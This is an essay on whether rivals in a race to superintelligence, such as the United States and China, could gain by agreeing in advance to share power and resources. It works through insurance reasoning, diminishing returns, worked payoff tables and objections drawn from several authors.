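# Agreeing to share the future before anyone knows who will win an AI race

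## The race, the prize and the proposed agreement

In a sharing agreement, rivals racing to build superintelligent AI commit, before anyone knows who will win, to leave the others a stated share of resources or power if they win. The worry behind the idea is that AI far more capable than any human might let the first government or company to control it dominate everyone else. While the winner is unknown, every contender has some chance of getting everything and some chance of getting almost nothing, so all of them may prefer to agree in advance to share.

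In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare a guarantee of controlling 20% of power and resources after superintelligence arrives with a 20% chance of controlling 100%. They think the United States and China would each value the guarantee more. If so, the two countries could bind themselves now to a deal under which the winner respects the loser's sovereignty and shares the benefits. They would need to agree before the race is decided, because afterwards the winner would have no incentive to share.

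The 20% is an illustration, not an estimate of anyone's odds. A one-in-five chance of everything is equal on average to a guaranteed fifth, so the guarantee can only be better for a country if the first fifth of the future matters more to it than the fifths after it.

### Who is racing, and how close it is

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that an actor races when it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly because it wants to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before others. By AGI they mean AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They add that a race needs a finishing line, so there is no GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the contest. A decisive strategic advantage would end the AGI race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to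 let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. A sharing agreement is a promise about how the holder would use that lead.

The rivals in most of this literature are the United States and China, but the reasoning also applies to companies, coalitions and even movements with different values.

It is not clear that the two countries are racing in this strict sense. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to get to AGI first, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote both but point out that little else looks like an arms race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, China does not appear in public to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and Washington has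 repeatedly loosened its limits on selling China advanced chips. They fear that talk of a race will start one. The distinction matters less for a sharing agreement, because one country could still come out ahead even if both were developing the technology for ordinary commercial reasons.

On available measurements, the United States leads and China is not far behind. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States. In figures that predate the models of mid-2026, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. On the same index, open-weight models, which anyone can download and which most Chinese developers favour, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released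 Kimi K3 and claimed that it performed about as well as the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), said it was probably the most capable Chinese model at the time and the best open-weight model from anywhere. By October the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), had put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Months are a more useful measure here, because a gap of a few points on a test could take a week or a year to close.

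Chinese developers have kept the race close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission, attributes China's success to its habit of publishing its models, because wide adoption leads to faster improvement, which leads to more adoption. So neither side can be sure of the result, though few outsiders would say the odds are even.

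### Whether the winner would take everything

A seven-month lead might matter more in AI than in most industries because of what many researchers call an intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total mental work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. They argue that once AI can stand in for human researchers, the world could see a century of technological progress in under ten years. At ten times the old pace, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress.

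There are two main accounts of how such a lead would turn into dominance. The first is the military worry, described by Rendall and colleagues, that advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through, and so remove the rival's nuclear deterrent. The second requires no fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that the Earth receives only a tiny fraction of the Sun's output, so industry in space could become far larger than all industry on Earth. Whoever got there first could turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and remains powerful today largely because of that land.

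Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are sceptical. Imagine that AI improves through numbered levels. An actor at level 30 might well dominate one at level 15, but it is much less obvious that it could dominate one at level 29. On this view, dominance depends on the size of the gap, and gaps are hard to maintain. A follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). It can also steal the model. Common estimates put AI companies' security in 2025 at about two or three on a five-point scale, where only the top score means keeping out a determined and well-funded state. A government that saw itself losing could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

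Some of the doubts are about weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, which have to be manufactured. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues also discuss, expects that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. An intelligence explosion might also produce a decisive advantage that no human holds, because the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it.

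Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't call these doubts conclusive, and they are right not to, since AI could also help the leader secure its models, for example. But the doubts do lower the value of a sharing agreement. If no lead ever becomes decisive, each country can expect a reasonable part of the future without a deal, so there is less to insure against. Insurance can still be worthwhile, since people insure houses that will very probably never burn. Calculations that take a decisive advantage for granted, however, describe the extreme case. The main one, in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), assumes that one side is certain to gain such an advantage if there is no deal.

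### What the argument borrows from insurance

If a house worth $300,000 has a one in 100 chance of burning down this year, the average loss is $3,000. Many owners would pay more than that, say $4,000, for a policy that covers the full value.

Homeowners who buy fire insurance are acting reasonably. Losing the house costs 75 times as much money as the premium, but to most owners it is more than 100 times as bad, because the premium only reduces what they can spend on things like holidays, while a fire leaves them without a home. Economists call this diminishing returns, or concave value, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less value than the one before. Someone with diminishing returns will be risk-averse, preferring a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

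The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a person values as much as the gamble. If the owner would pay at most $5,000 for the policy, a year of owning the house uninsured is worth a certain $295,000 to her, even though the average outcome is $297,000. The $2,000 difference is the surplus, which is what remains of the total after each party receives its certainty equivalent. At a premium of $4,000, the owner gets half of the surplus. The insurer, which has thousands of other customers and is barely affected by one fire, can expect to keep the other half.

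Both sides of the insurance contract gain ex ante, that is, judged before anyone knows whether there will be a fire. One of them always loses ex post, or judged afterwards, because either the owner has paid $4,000 for nothing or the insurer owes $300,000. Forethought gives the example of a house struck by lightning, where the owner and insurer can improve each other's prospects only before the strike. Forethought also distinguishes the ordinary ex post regret that everybody accepts when buying insurance from discovering that the deal was unwise even given what one knew when signing it.

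No outside insurer could compensate a country for losing the world to a rival in an AI race. The rivals would have to insure each other, with the winner giving the loser a share of what it won. It may be impossible to force the winner to do so, whereas a homeowner can sue an insurer that refuses to pay.

### Where the idea came from

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes two movements racing to build the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each. Tomasik then imagines a compromise in which the welfarists remove about 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such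 as insects that no larger animal depends on. Each side might value this compromise at 60.

Part of the gain in this example comes from the two movements wanting different things. Tomasik adds that a compromise removes uncertainty, which benefits risk-averse parties the way insurance does. He credits Carl Shulman with pointing out how risk aversion encourages cooperation, and says the essay as a whole draws heavily on Shulman's ideas.

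Bostrom made the related suggestion in *Superintelligence* the following year that collaboration on AI is best begun early, while the parties do not yet know which of them will benefit most from it. The summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on the book, also notes that few people at such an early date think the matter important enough to negotiate over. As an interim measure, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the same post, objected that many of Bostrom's proposals make sense only if AI turns out to be fairly easy to improve, and make less sense if progress is slow and difficult.

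In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn proposed an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains from superintelligence. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse listed power-sharing among the opportunities that close before superintelligence can help. They were answering people who would leave every problem except AI safety for superintelligence to solve. Forethought, the research organisation that published their paper, followed in March 2026 with a longer treatment that includes worked numbers, possible means of enforcement and a set of objections. That the argument keeps reappearing is only weak evidence that it is right, because these authors read one another. Shulman, for example, appears in the acknowledgements of both the 2020 paper and Tomasik's.

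### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for a sharing agreement depends on the following.

1. The outcome is uncertain. The odds need not be even, but each party must see a real chance of losing, and the parties need roughly the same view of the odds. Two rivals who each feel 80% sure of victory will both ask for too much.
2. Without a deal, the winner takes nearly everything. This sets the disagreement point, which is what each party can expect if they make no agreement.
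3. The parties have diminishing returns. A fifth of the future must be worth more than a fifth as much as the whole. Tomasik gives an example of an agent for whom it is not: one that wants to build a single happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would then be worth only a quarter as much as all of it, and the agent would rather toss a coin for the lot.
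4. Something can enforce the deal. Otherwise there is a commitment problem: the winner will later gain by breaking its word and cannot now bind itself. Forethought concedes that sanctions and a bad reputation would mean little to a power that could dominate the world by reneging.
5. The parties are not giving up a better option, such as not racing.

If all five hold, there is some division of the future that every party, before the winner is known, prefers to taking its chances. This conclusion doesn't identify that division or show any benefit to people whom the parties leave out of the deal.

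The fifth premise is easy to overlook, because Forethought's calculation compares the deal only with a contest for decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare racing with restraint. In the usual picture, each side scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing raises the risk of war and of AI escaping human control, and they lower the lone racer's score from 4 to 3, because it may never gain a decisive advantage. The scores only rank the outcomes. Under the new ranking, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, and both do better by holding back than by racing each other. Holding back would also leave both better off than racing under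 a promise to share, if the race ended with neither of them in control of the AI.

But a country that expects its rival to race still scores 1 by racing and 0 by abstaining. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to do so. They may be right about the United States and China. Where the parties don't trust each other to hold back, though, mutual restraint is not really an option, so a promised share only has to be better for them than racing.

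## Why a certain share can be worth more than a chance of everything

A sharing agreement can benefit both rivals even though it creates no resources. If two rivals have even odds of winning the whole future and agree to take half each, the average amount each can expect stays the same. But both can gain from the certainty, just as a homeowner can gain by paying an insurer more than her average loss.

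### Jensen's inequality

In Forethought's simplest example, what is in effect a coin toss decides which of two parties gets 100 units of resources and which gets 25. Both value resources at their square root, so 100 units are worth 10, 25 units are worth 5, and the toss is worth 7.5 on average. If they agree beforehand to pool what they get and divide it equally, each is sure of 62.5 units, which are worth about 7.9, so both prefer to pool.

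The general rule is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For any value function u with diminishing returns, and any uncertain amount R,

u(E[R]) > E[u(R)]

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. In words, the value of the average amount is greater than the average of the values. To see why, draw a graph of value against resources. With diminishing returns the line is a curve that gets flatter as it goes up. Mark the points for 25 and 100 units and join them with a ruler. The coin toss is worth the height of the ruled line at its midpoint, which is 7.5. Having 62.5 units for certain is worth the height of the curve directly above, which is 7.9. If the curve were a straight line the two heights would be the same, and certainty would be worth nothing extra.

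If each extra unit of resources is worth less to a side than the one before, some deal will leave both sides better off, whatever the odds. Suppose one side has a 90% chance of winning everything. If the two sides agree that it will get 90% of the resources and its rival 10%, each is certain to get what it would have got on average from the race, so both are better off. This is true however quickly the value of extra resources falls, but the size of the gain depends heavily on how it falls.

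The argument also depends on the two sides' fortunes differing. Neighbours can insure each other against a fire in one house, but not against a flood that destroys the whole street. In a race, one side wins exactly when the other loses, so sharing can remove all the risk that comes from not knowing who will win. It can't protect anyone against an AI that escapes human control, because there would be no winner to share with the loser.

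### The 10,000-unit example

In Forethought's main calculation, the United States and China each start with 10 units of resources. Whichever country gains a decisive strategic advantage ends up with 10,000 units, and the other ends up with 1. Forethought assumes that both countries care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so it measures value as the base-10 logarithm of resources. Going from 1 unit to 10 therefore adds one point of value, the same as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Winning is worth 4 points and losing is worth 0.

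At even odds, the race is worth 2 points to each country. The logarithm of 100 is also 2, so each country's certainty equivalent is 100 units. Each would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 1% of the prize to a coin toss for all of it. The two countries need only 200 units between them, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. They could lose almost 98% of the future and, by their own valuations, be no worse off than if they had raced.

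The obvious deal is 5,000 units each, which is worth about 3.7 points to each country. Compared with racing, an equal split takes 0.3 points from the country that would have won and gives 3.7 to the one that would have lost. Sharing is therefore worthwhile for a country unless it thinks it is more than about 12 times as likely to win as to lose. Forethought calculates that both countries therefore prefer an equal split to a race whenever the American chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

 

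A country with a 90% chance of winning would control 9,000 units on average if it raced, yet it would accept a guaranteed 5,000 to avoid the 10% chance of ending up with 1 unit.

For other odds, let p be the probability that the United States wins. The race is worth 4p points to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. Their certainty equivalents are therefore 10^(4p) and 10^(4(1 − p)) units, and the surplus is

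10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus | Surplus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 9% |

The surplus shrinks as the odds become lopsided, because the leader's minimum rises by thousands of units while the follower's can fall by at most 99. If the United States has a 99% chance of winning, a deal is still possible, but only if it gets at least 91% of everything. Even with a 10% chance of winning, China would settle for 2.5 units, a quarter of what it has today.

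The same formula applies to MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison of a guaranteed 20% with a 20% chance of everything. A country with a 20% chance of winning values the race at about 6 units. A guaranteed 20% is 2,000 units, over 300 times as much.

### How far the result depends on the numbers

*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954, translated from a Latin paper of 1738) assumes that the value of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns. An extra ducat is worth half as much to someone with 100,000 ducats as to someone with 50,000. Under this assumption, value grows as the logarithm of wealth.

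It also follows that the certainty equivalent of an even gamble is the square root of the product of its two outcomes. Bernoulli imagined two players who each have 100 ducats and bet 50 on a fair game. Each will end up with either 50 or 150 ducats. The square root of 50 × 150 is a little under 87, so each player loses the equivalent of about 13 ducats by playing. The loss grows as they stake more of their fortune, and Bernoulli concluded that "a man who risks his entire fortune acts like a simpleton". In Forethought's race the outcomes are 10,000 and 1, so the certainty equivalent of an even gamble between them is 100.

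Bernoulli's paper also quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer tried a different curve, the square root, on which 40 million ducats give twice as much satisfaction as 10 million. Both men wanted to explain a puzzle about a coin game. The game pays one ducat if the first head comes on the first toss, two if it comes on the second, four if on the third, and so on. The average payout is infinite, but no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats to play. Both curves solve the puzzle, with similar results. The game is worth 2 ducats on Bernoulli's curve, to a player who owns nothing else, and about 2.9 on Cramer's.

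The choice of curve matters a great deal in the AI race. On the square-root curve, winning is worth 100 points and losing is worth 1, so the race at even odds is worth 50.5. The certainty equivalent is 50.5 squared, or about 2,550 units. Each country now needs over a quarter of the prize to agree to share, instead of a hundredth, and the surplus falls by half, to about 4,900 units.

The curves differ in how much value each doubling of resources adds. On the logarithmic curve, every doubling adds the same amount. On the square-root curve, each doubling adds about 1.4 times as much as the one before. For an actor with linear value, to whom every unit matters equally, each doubling adds twice as much.

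| Value function | Worth of each doubling, compared with the last | Certainty equivalent at even odds | Surplus at even odds | Odds at which both accept an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | The same | 100 | 9,800 | 8% to 92% |
| Square root | 1.4 times | 2,550 | 4,900 | 30% to 70% |
| Linear | 2 times | 5,000 | None | 50% only |

(The last row ignores the single unit that the loser keeps.)

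The curve matters even more when one side is ahead. On the logarithmic curve, a country with a 90% chance of winning would accept half of the future. On the square-root curve it would insist on 81%, and the surplus would be 18% of the total instead of 60%. So a strong favourite's willingness to split the future evenly depends on the logarithm, but its willingness to accept less than everything does not. Forethought chose the logarithm to make the example concrete, without measurements showing that real governments or movements resemble it.

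For some people, the value of money doesn't rise smoothly with the amount. Bernoulli mentions a rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs another 2,000 to buy his freedom. Given a choice between 1,000 ducats for certain and a coin toss for 2,000, he would be wise to toss the coin, because 1,000 ducats would leave him in prison. Bernoulli thought such cases very rare, but a movement that wants to stop something from ever happening anywhere would be in the same position, since controlling half of the universe would not achieve its goal.

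The result also depends on how much the loser keeps. Suppose the total stays at 10,000 units, value is logarithmic and the odds are even, but the loser keeps more.

| Loser keeps | Winner gets | Certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 995 | 8,010 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |

If the loser keeps a tenth of the future, the surplus is less than half of what Forethought calculates, even with no change in anyone's attitude to risk. A harsher defeat makes the surplus larger. If the loser kept a hundredth of a unit, each side would settle for 10 units. If the loser might keep nothing, the logarithm would be minus infinity, and any guaranteed share, however small, would be better than racing. That last result is an artefact of using a logarithm and is not a sound basis for policy.

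On the logarithmic curve, only the ratio between the winner's and loser's payoffs matters, so a larger prize strengthens the case for sharing as much as a harsher defeat does. If the prize were a million units and the loser were left with 1, each side would accept as little as a thousandth of the total. The 98% surplus therefore depends as much on the chosen payoffs of 10,000 and 1 as on the chosen curve.

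### When only one side minds the risk

Sharing can benefit both sides even if only one has diminishing returns. Tomasik points out that insurance benefits both customers, who are risk-averse about a few million dollars, and insurance companies, which are not.

*Demand for Insurance* (2009), a set of Princeton University lecture notes, explains why an insurer can worry so little about risk. If it covers many similar houses whose fires are independent, its total payout remains uncertain, but the average payout per house becomes very predictable. Its shareholders may also be indifferent to the risk if fires are unrelated to the rest of the market's performance.

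An insurer and his customer can both gain from a policy even if they have the same value function, as long as the insurer is rich enough. Bernoulli describes a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to St Petersburg at a time of year when five ships in 100 are lost. The average loss is 500 rubles and the premium is 800. With a logarithmic value function, the merchant should buy the insurance if he has less than about 5,043 rubles besides the cargo. Someone with the same function should offer it if he has more than about 14,243.

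In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob will each receive 100 units if the pie is large or 10 if it is small, with equal probability. Annie is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about the average, so she values this gamble at 55. Bob's value is logarithmic, so the gamble is worth only a certain 32 to him. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the pie is large and she will pay him 8 if it is small. Bob now gets 70 or 18, which he values as much as a certain 35.5, even though his average has fallen from 55 to 44. Annie gets 130 or 2, and her average rises to 66. They could shift more of the risk to Annie, since according to *Risk sharing example*, a Northwestern University teaching note, it is most efficient for the risk-neutral person to bear all of it.

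An AI race is different, because in Forethought's model the total to divide is the same whoever wins. If one side receives a fixed amount, so does the other, and neither bears any risk. Suppose that China has logarithmic value, the United States is risk-neutral and the odds are even. To accept a guaranteed share, China needs at least 100 units and the United States needs at least 5,000, which leaves 4,900 of the 10,000 to bargain over. They might agree on 7,000 for the United States and 3,000 for China. The United States would then be 2,000 units better off on average, and China would get 30 times the least it would accept. The United States would gain nothing from an equal split, since it already expects half on average, so it would want more than half in return for insuring China against losing.

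Even an actor that likes gambling can be worth dealing with. Suppose an actor values any quantity of resources at the square of that quantity, like Tomasik's builder of a single happy brain. At even odds, it would need at least 7,071 units to give up the race. Two such actors would need over 14,000 between them, which is more than the 10,000 available. But if its rival is the cautious China of the last example, the two minimums add up to about 7,171, which leaves over 2,800 units to share.

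### Rivals who want different things

Even if nobody minds risk, rivals can still gain from a deal if they want different things. This is partly why Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists each value their compromise at 60 and racing at 50. The ecologists keep only 40% of the animals, but these include the ones they care about most.

On a graph with one side's value on each axis, the possible results of racing form a straight line from total victory for one side to total victory for the other, and the odds determine the point on the line. The possible compromises form a curve that bulges out above the line. On one such curve, which Tomasik uses as an illustration, the ecologists' value is 100 minus a hundredth of the square of the welfarists' value. If both sides got the same value on this curve, each would get about 62.

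Some of the ecologists' gain again comes from diminishing returns, because the compromise keeps a few members of every species, and a few provide most of the diversity they want. Removing insects before large animals is a purer case of trade. It would work even if the ecologists placed a fixed value on each animal, however many there were, as long as they valued keeping a large animal, relative to keeping an insect, more than the welfarists valued removing a large animal, relative to removing an insect.

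Tomasik's other example doesn't involve diminishing returns. One faction wants to fill the universe with simulations of happy lives, and the other wants to fill it with paperclips. Both are risk-neutral, so each values a 50% chance of everything the same as a guaranteed half. But the first faction mainly needs stars, for energy, and the second mainly needs planets, for iron and carbon, so the first should trade planets from its half for stars from the second's.

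Suppose the first faction values all the stars at 75 points and all the planets at 25, while the paperclip faction values them the other way round. At even odds, racing is worth 50 points to each. If the first faction takes the stars and the paperclip faction takes the planets, each gets 75. Trading can also benefit both at uneven odds. If the first faction has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 80 points to it and 20 to its rival. In a trade, it could keep all the stars and 60% of the planets, for 90 points, and the paperclip faction would get 30 from the remaining planets.

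Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists other differences that could let rivals make a trade. Some may care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, and some may want their share sooner. A group that wants a familiar, common-sense utopia could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to a group that wants as much total wellbeing as possible. Each would get nearly everything it wanted. Two countries that each care mainly about governing their own territory could make a similar trade on a smaller scale.

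Sometimes the parties don't need to divide anything. If one group values bliss and another values wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls something that serves two sets of values at once a "hybrid good". Similar values don't necessarily make hybrid goods easier to create. Two people who care most about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods in a single act.

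The extreme case is Tomasik's race between a paperclip faction, with a two-thirds chance of winning, and a staple faction, with a one-third chance. Both want the same metal, each values every extra tonne as much as the last, and neither values what the other makes. The paperclip faction will not accept less than two-thirds of the metal and the staple faction will not accept less than one-third, so the only deal acceptable to both gives each exactly what it could expect from racing. Both are therefore indifferent between that deal and a race. A deal could benefit both if they could make something they both valued, such as a staple with room for a paperclip inside it. Forethought thinks such an overlap is unlikely when both sides value resources linearly and each has a very particular idea of the best way to use them.

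This assumes that racing does no damage. Tomasik describes two evenly matched bull seals that could fight over 100 cows or take 50 each. Each would get 50 cows on average either way, but sharing would avoid the injuries. If a race between the paperclip and staple factions would destroy a tenth of the metal, the minimum shares they would accept would fall to 60% and 30% of the original amount, leaving 10% to divide between them.

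## Which rivals have diminishing returns and which do not

Forethought gives the United States and China the same logarithmic value function. A real race could also involve individual rulers, companies or movements, and for some of them a tenth of the future might be worth no more than a tenth as much as all of it.

### People who want a good life

A person who wants a long and comfortable life should be easy to satisfy. MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures*, an essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, that humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, containing 10²² stars. That is more than a trillion stars for everyone alive today. If one side in a race gave up 99% of them, it could still offer every human being 12 billion. One participant in a discussion of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* expects such abundance to satisfy selfish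 desires almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds.

Bostrom was less sure that this pattern would last. According to *Superintelligence 28*, he warned that returns might diminish less in future if resources could buy more time, rather than entertainments nobody has time for. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists other biological limits on humans, such as how much joy they can feel and how many children they can have. A digital mind might escape these limits. In one of MacAskill's examples, someone who could copy herself might value 2,000 blissful copies twice as much as 1,000. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that people might collect galaxies like stamps.

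Most people also care about others, and extra resources lose value more slowly when used for that purpose. MacAskill writes the value of such a person's resources as f(x) + y, where x is what she spends on herself, y is what she spends on others, and f is a curve with diminishing returns. Suppose she rates control of the universe at 100 points. Her own good life, which takes a sliver of the resources, accounts for 90 of them. The other 10 come from the good she could do with the rest, and are proportional to how much of it she has. If losing the race would kill her, a coin toss for everything is worth 50 points, so she would be far better off with a guaranteed sliver, which is worth 90. If she instead gives 10 points to her own life and 90 to the rest, she needs 44% of the universe before she will give up the coin toss.

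The result changes if the loser can still expect a good life. Then only the resources she would spend on others are at stake, and with either set of weights she would accept no less than half. So a person's desire for comfort supports a sharing agreement only if losing the race would take that comfort away.

Today's billionaires offer weak evidence about how quickly selfish wants run out. By MacAskill's estimate, they own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. But they probably reinvest most of the rest, so gifts may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. This pattern would fit people who have run short of things to buy, but also people who want to own more for its own sake.

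### Rulers, states and companies

A ruler may have more to lose than most people, since he could lose his office or his life if defeated. A reader's comment in *Superintelligence 28* names Stalin, Hitler and Mao among rulers who would use every available means to stay in power, and concludes that whoever gets superintelligence first must use it to suppress all rivals. But a ruler who mainly wants to control his own country until he dies would get nearly all of what he wants from a modest guaranteed share, while one who wants to be obeyed everywhere would not. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart, and the first has some reason to pose as the second, because it might get him a larger share.

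A state that wants security also has diminishing returns, to some extent. Once it has enough weapons and energy to make any attack on it hopeless, having more adds little to its security. But how much is enough depends on what its rival has.

Suppose each country in Forethought's 10,000-unit example cares only about the ratio of its holdings to the other's, and values that ratio by its logarithm. Winning is then worth 4 points, losing −4 and an equal split 0. Racing at even odds is also worth 0 on average, so neither country gains by agreeing to share equally. Other divisions don't help, because any gain for one country is an equal loss for the other. The surplus, which was 98% of the total when each country cared about its own holdings, disappears.

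This happens because being ahead is exactly as good as being behind is bad. Governments may not weigh the two equally. If two countries each rate dominance at 100, parity at 80 and subjection at 0, both prefer parity to a coin toss between dominance and subjection, which is worth 50. A country that mostly fears being dominated can therefore make a deal even though it cares only about relative position. A rival that enjoys being ahead for its own sake is much harder to deal with. MacAskill imagines people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals have, and no division could satisfy two such rivals at once.

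Companies sometimes gamble, as Groupon, which sells discount vouchers, did in 2010 when it refused a $5.75 billion offer from Google. By 2012, Tomasik notes, the stock market valued Groupon at less than that. Shareholders can tolerate such risks if they have other investments. In an AI race, a shareholder who owns stock in several of the leading companies is already partly insured against any one of them losing. A founder whose fortune and life's work are in one company has no such protection and should be more interested in a deal. A company's attitude to sharing may therefore depend on whether its founder or its shareholders control it.

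### Altruists who count every galaxy

An impartial altruist could be a more stubborn rival than a selfish person. MacAskill calls a view of value bounded if no possible world could exceed some fixed amount of value. On an unbounded linear view, twice as many flourishing galaxies are always twice as good. Someone with this view would turn down a guaranteed Milky Way for a one-in-a-billion chance of all 20 billion galaxies, because the gamble is worth 20 galaxies on average. Two such altruists would gain nothing from certainty, but either could still gain on average by insuring a cautious rival against losing.

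MacAskill thinks it is wrong to value long shots so highly, and this is one reason to treat value as bounded. But a bounded view does not always make an altruist more willing to share. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, then everything humans could ever do would add only a tiny fraction to the total. Over so small a range, a smooth value curve is almost straight, so the altruist's returns barely diminish.

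The same thing happens on a logarithmic curve, although it has no upper limit. Suppose an altruist values the logarithm of all the resources in good use anywhere, and a million units are already in good use elsewhere. She has an even chance of winning a race that gives 10,000 units to the winner and 1 to the loser. She would need at least 4,988 units to accept a deal, but only 100 if she ignored the resources elsewhere. Two such altruists racing each other would have only 24 units left to divide after each got her minimum, instead of 9,800.

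Diminishing returns come back if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for humanity to get near it. An altruist with this view might be content with a flourishing solar system. However, MacAskill sees serious problems with such views. They can favour one option even when another gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value.

An altruist may not know which view is right. In one of MacAskill's examples, she gives three views equal credence. On an unbounded view, a happy, abundant society confined to our solar system has 0.0001 of the value of the best future humanity could achieve. On each of the two bounded views, it has 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so she would rather have that society for certain than toss a coin between the best future and extinction. This preference depends on treating the best future as equally important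 on all three views, which MacAskill calls an arbitrary choice. If she thinks more is at stake on the unbounded view, she may prefer the coin toss.

An altruist without diminishing returns may still have reason to be cautious. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers someone who values every unit of some good equally. Most people would allow her to take 30 units for certain over a 50% chance of 100, even though the gamble is worth 50 on average. Pettigrew argues that a theory of what is good does not dictate how much risk to take in pursuing it. If two altruists in a race would each settle for a guaranteed 30% of the universe, an agreement can give both of them that share and leave 40% to divide.

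Few people see the US or Chinese government as an impartial altruist, so linear views matter more for races between companies or movements. Linear views could become more common, though. MacAskill suggests that very rich people may turn to the wants for which returns diminish most slowly, and that reflection with the help of superintelligence may lead more people to linear views.

### Rivals who want all or nothing

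Tomasik describes a rival who wants to build a single happy brain and has increasing returns, because he values the brain by the square of its size. He would demand a share of the universe equal to the square root of his chance of winning, which is 32% if his chance is 10% and 95% if it is 90%. Two such rivals can never agree to divide the universe, because their demands add up to more than all of it whatever the odds.

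Tomasik thinks such agents are rare but worth watching for. MacAskill finds moral views with increasing returns very implausible, partly because people who held them would accept a high probability of human extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster. A designer could still build an AI with such goals.

Sacred values are a different problem. Someone may refuse to give up a holy site at any price, and Tomasik reports that offers of money seem to make people less willing to compromise on such things. He mentions abortion, disputes over holy lands and Iran's nuclear programme. A government that regards its independence as sacred might be insulted by an offer to trade it for a few million galaxies. Tomasik says people are more willing to give up one sacred value for another, so a deal may still be possible if each side concedes something sacred. For example, two governments could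 each renounce the right to rule the other's people before they discuss galaxies.

### Giving a dictator a share

Some proposals would have the United States and China develop advanced AI under a joint agreement, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's Plan A in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Suppose such an agreement also gave China a fraction of deep space, perhaps in proportion to its population, to use however it liked. A dictator could then have arbitrary power over an astronomical number of future people, possibly forever. If the agreement were enforceable, nobody would be allowed to stop him. Some people would find this deeply wrong even if most of his subjects had lives worth living.

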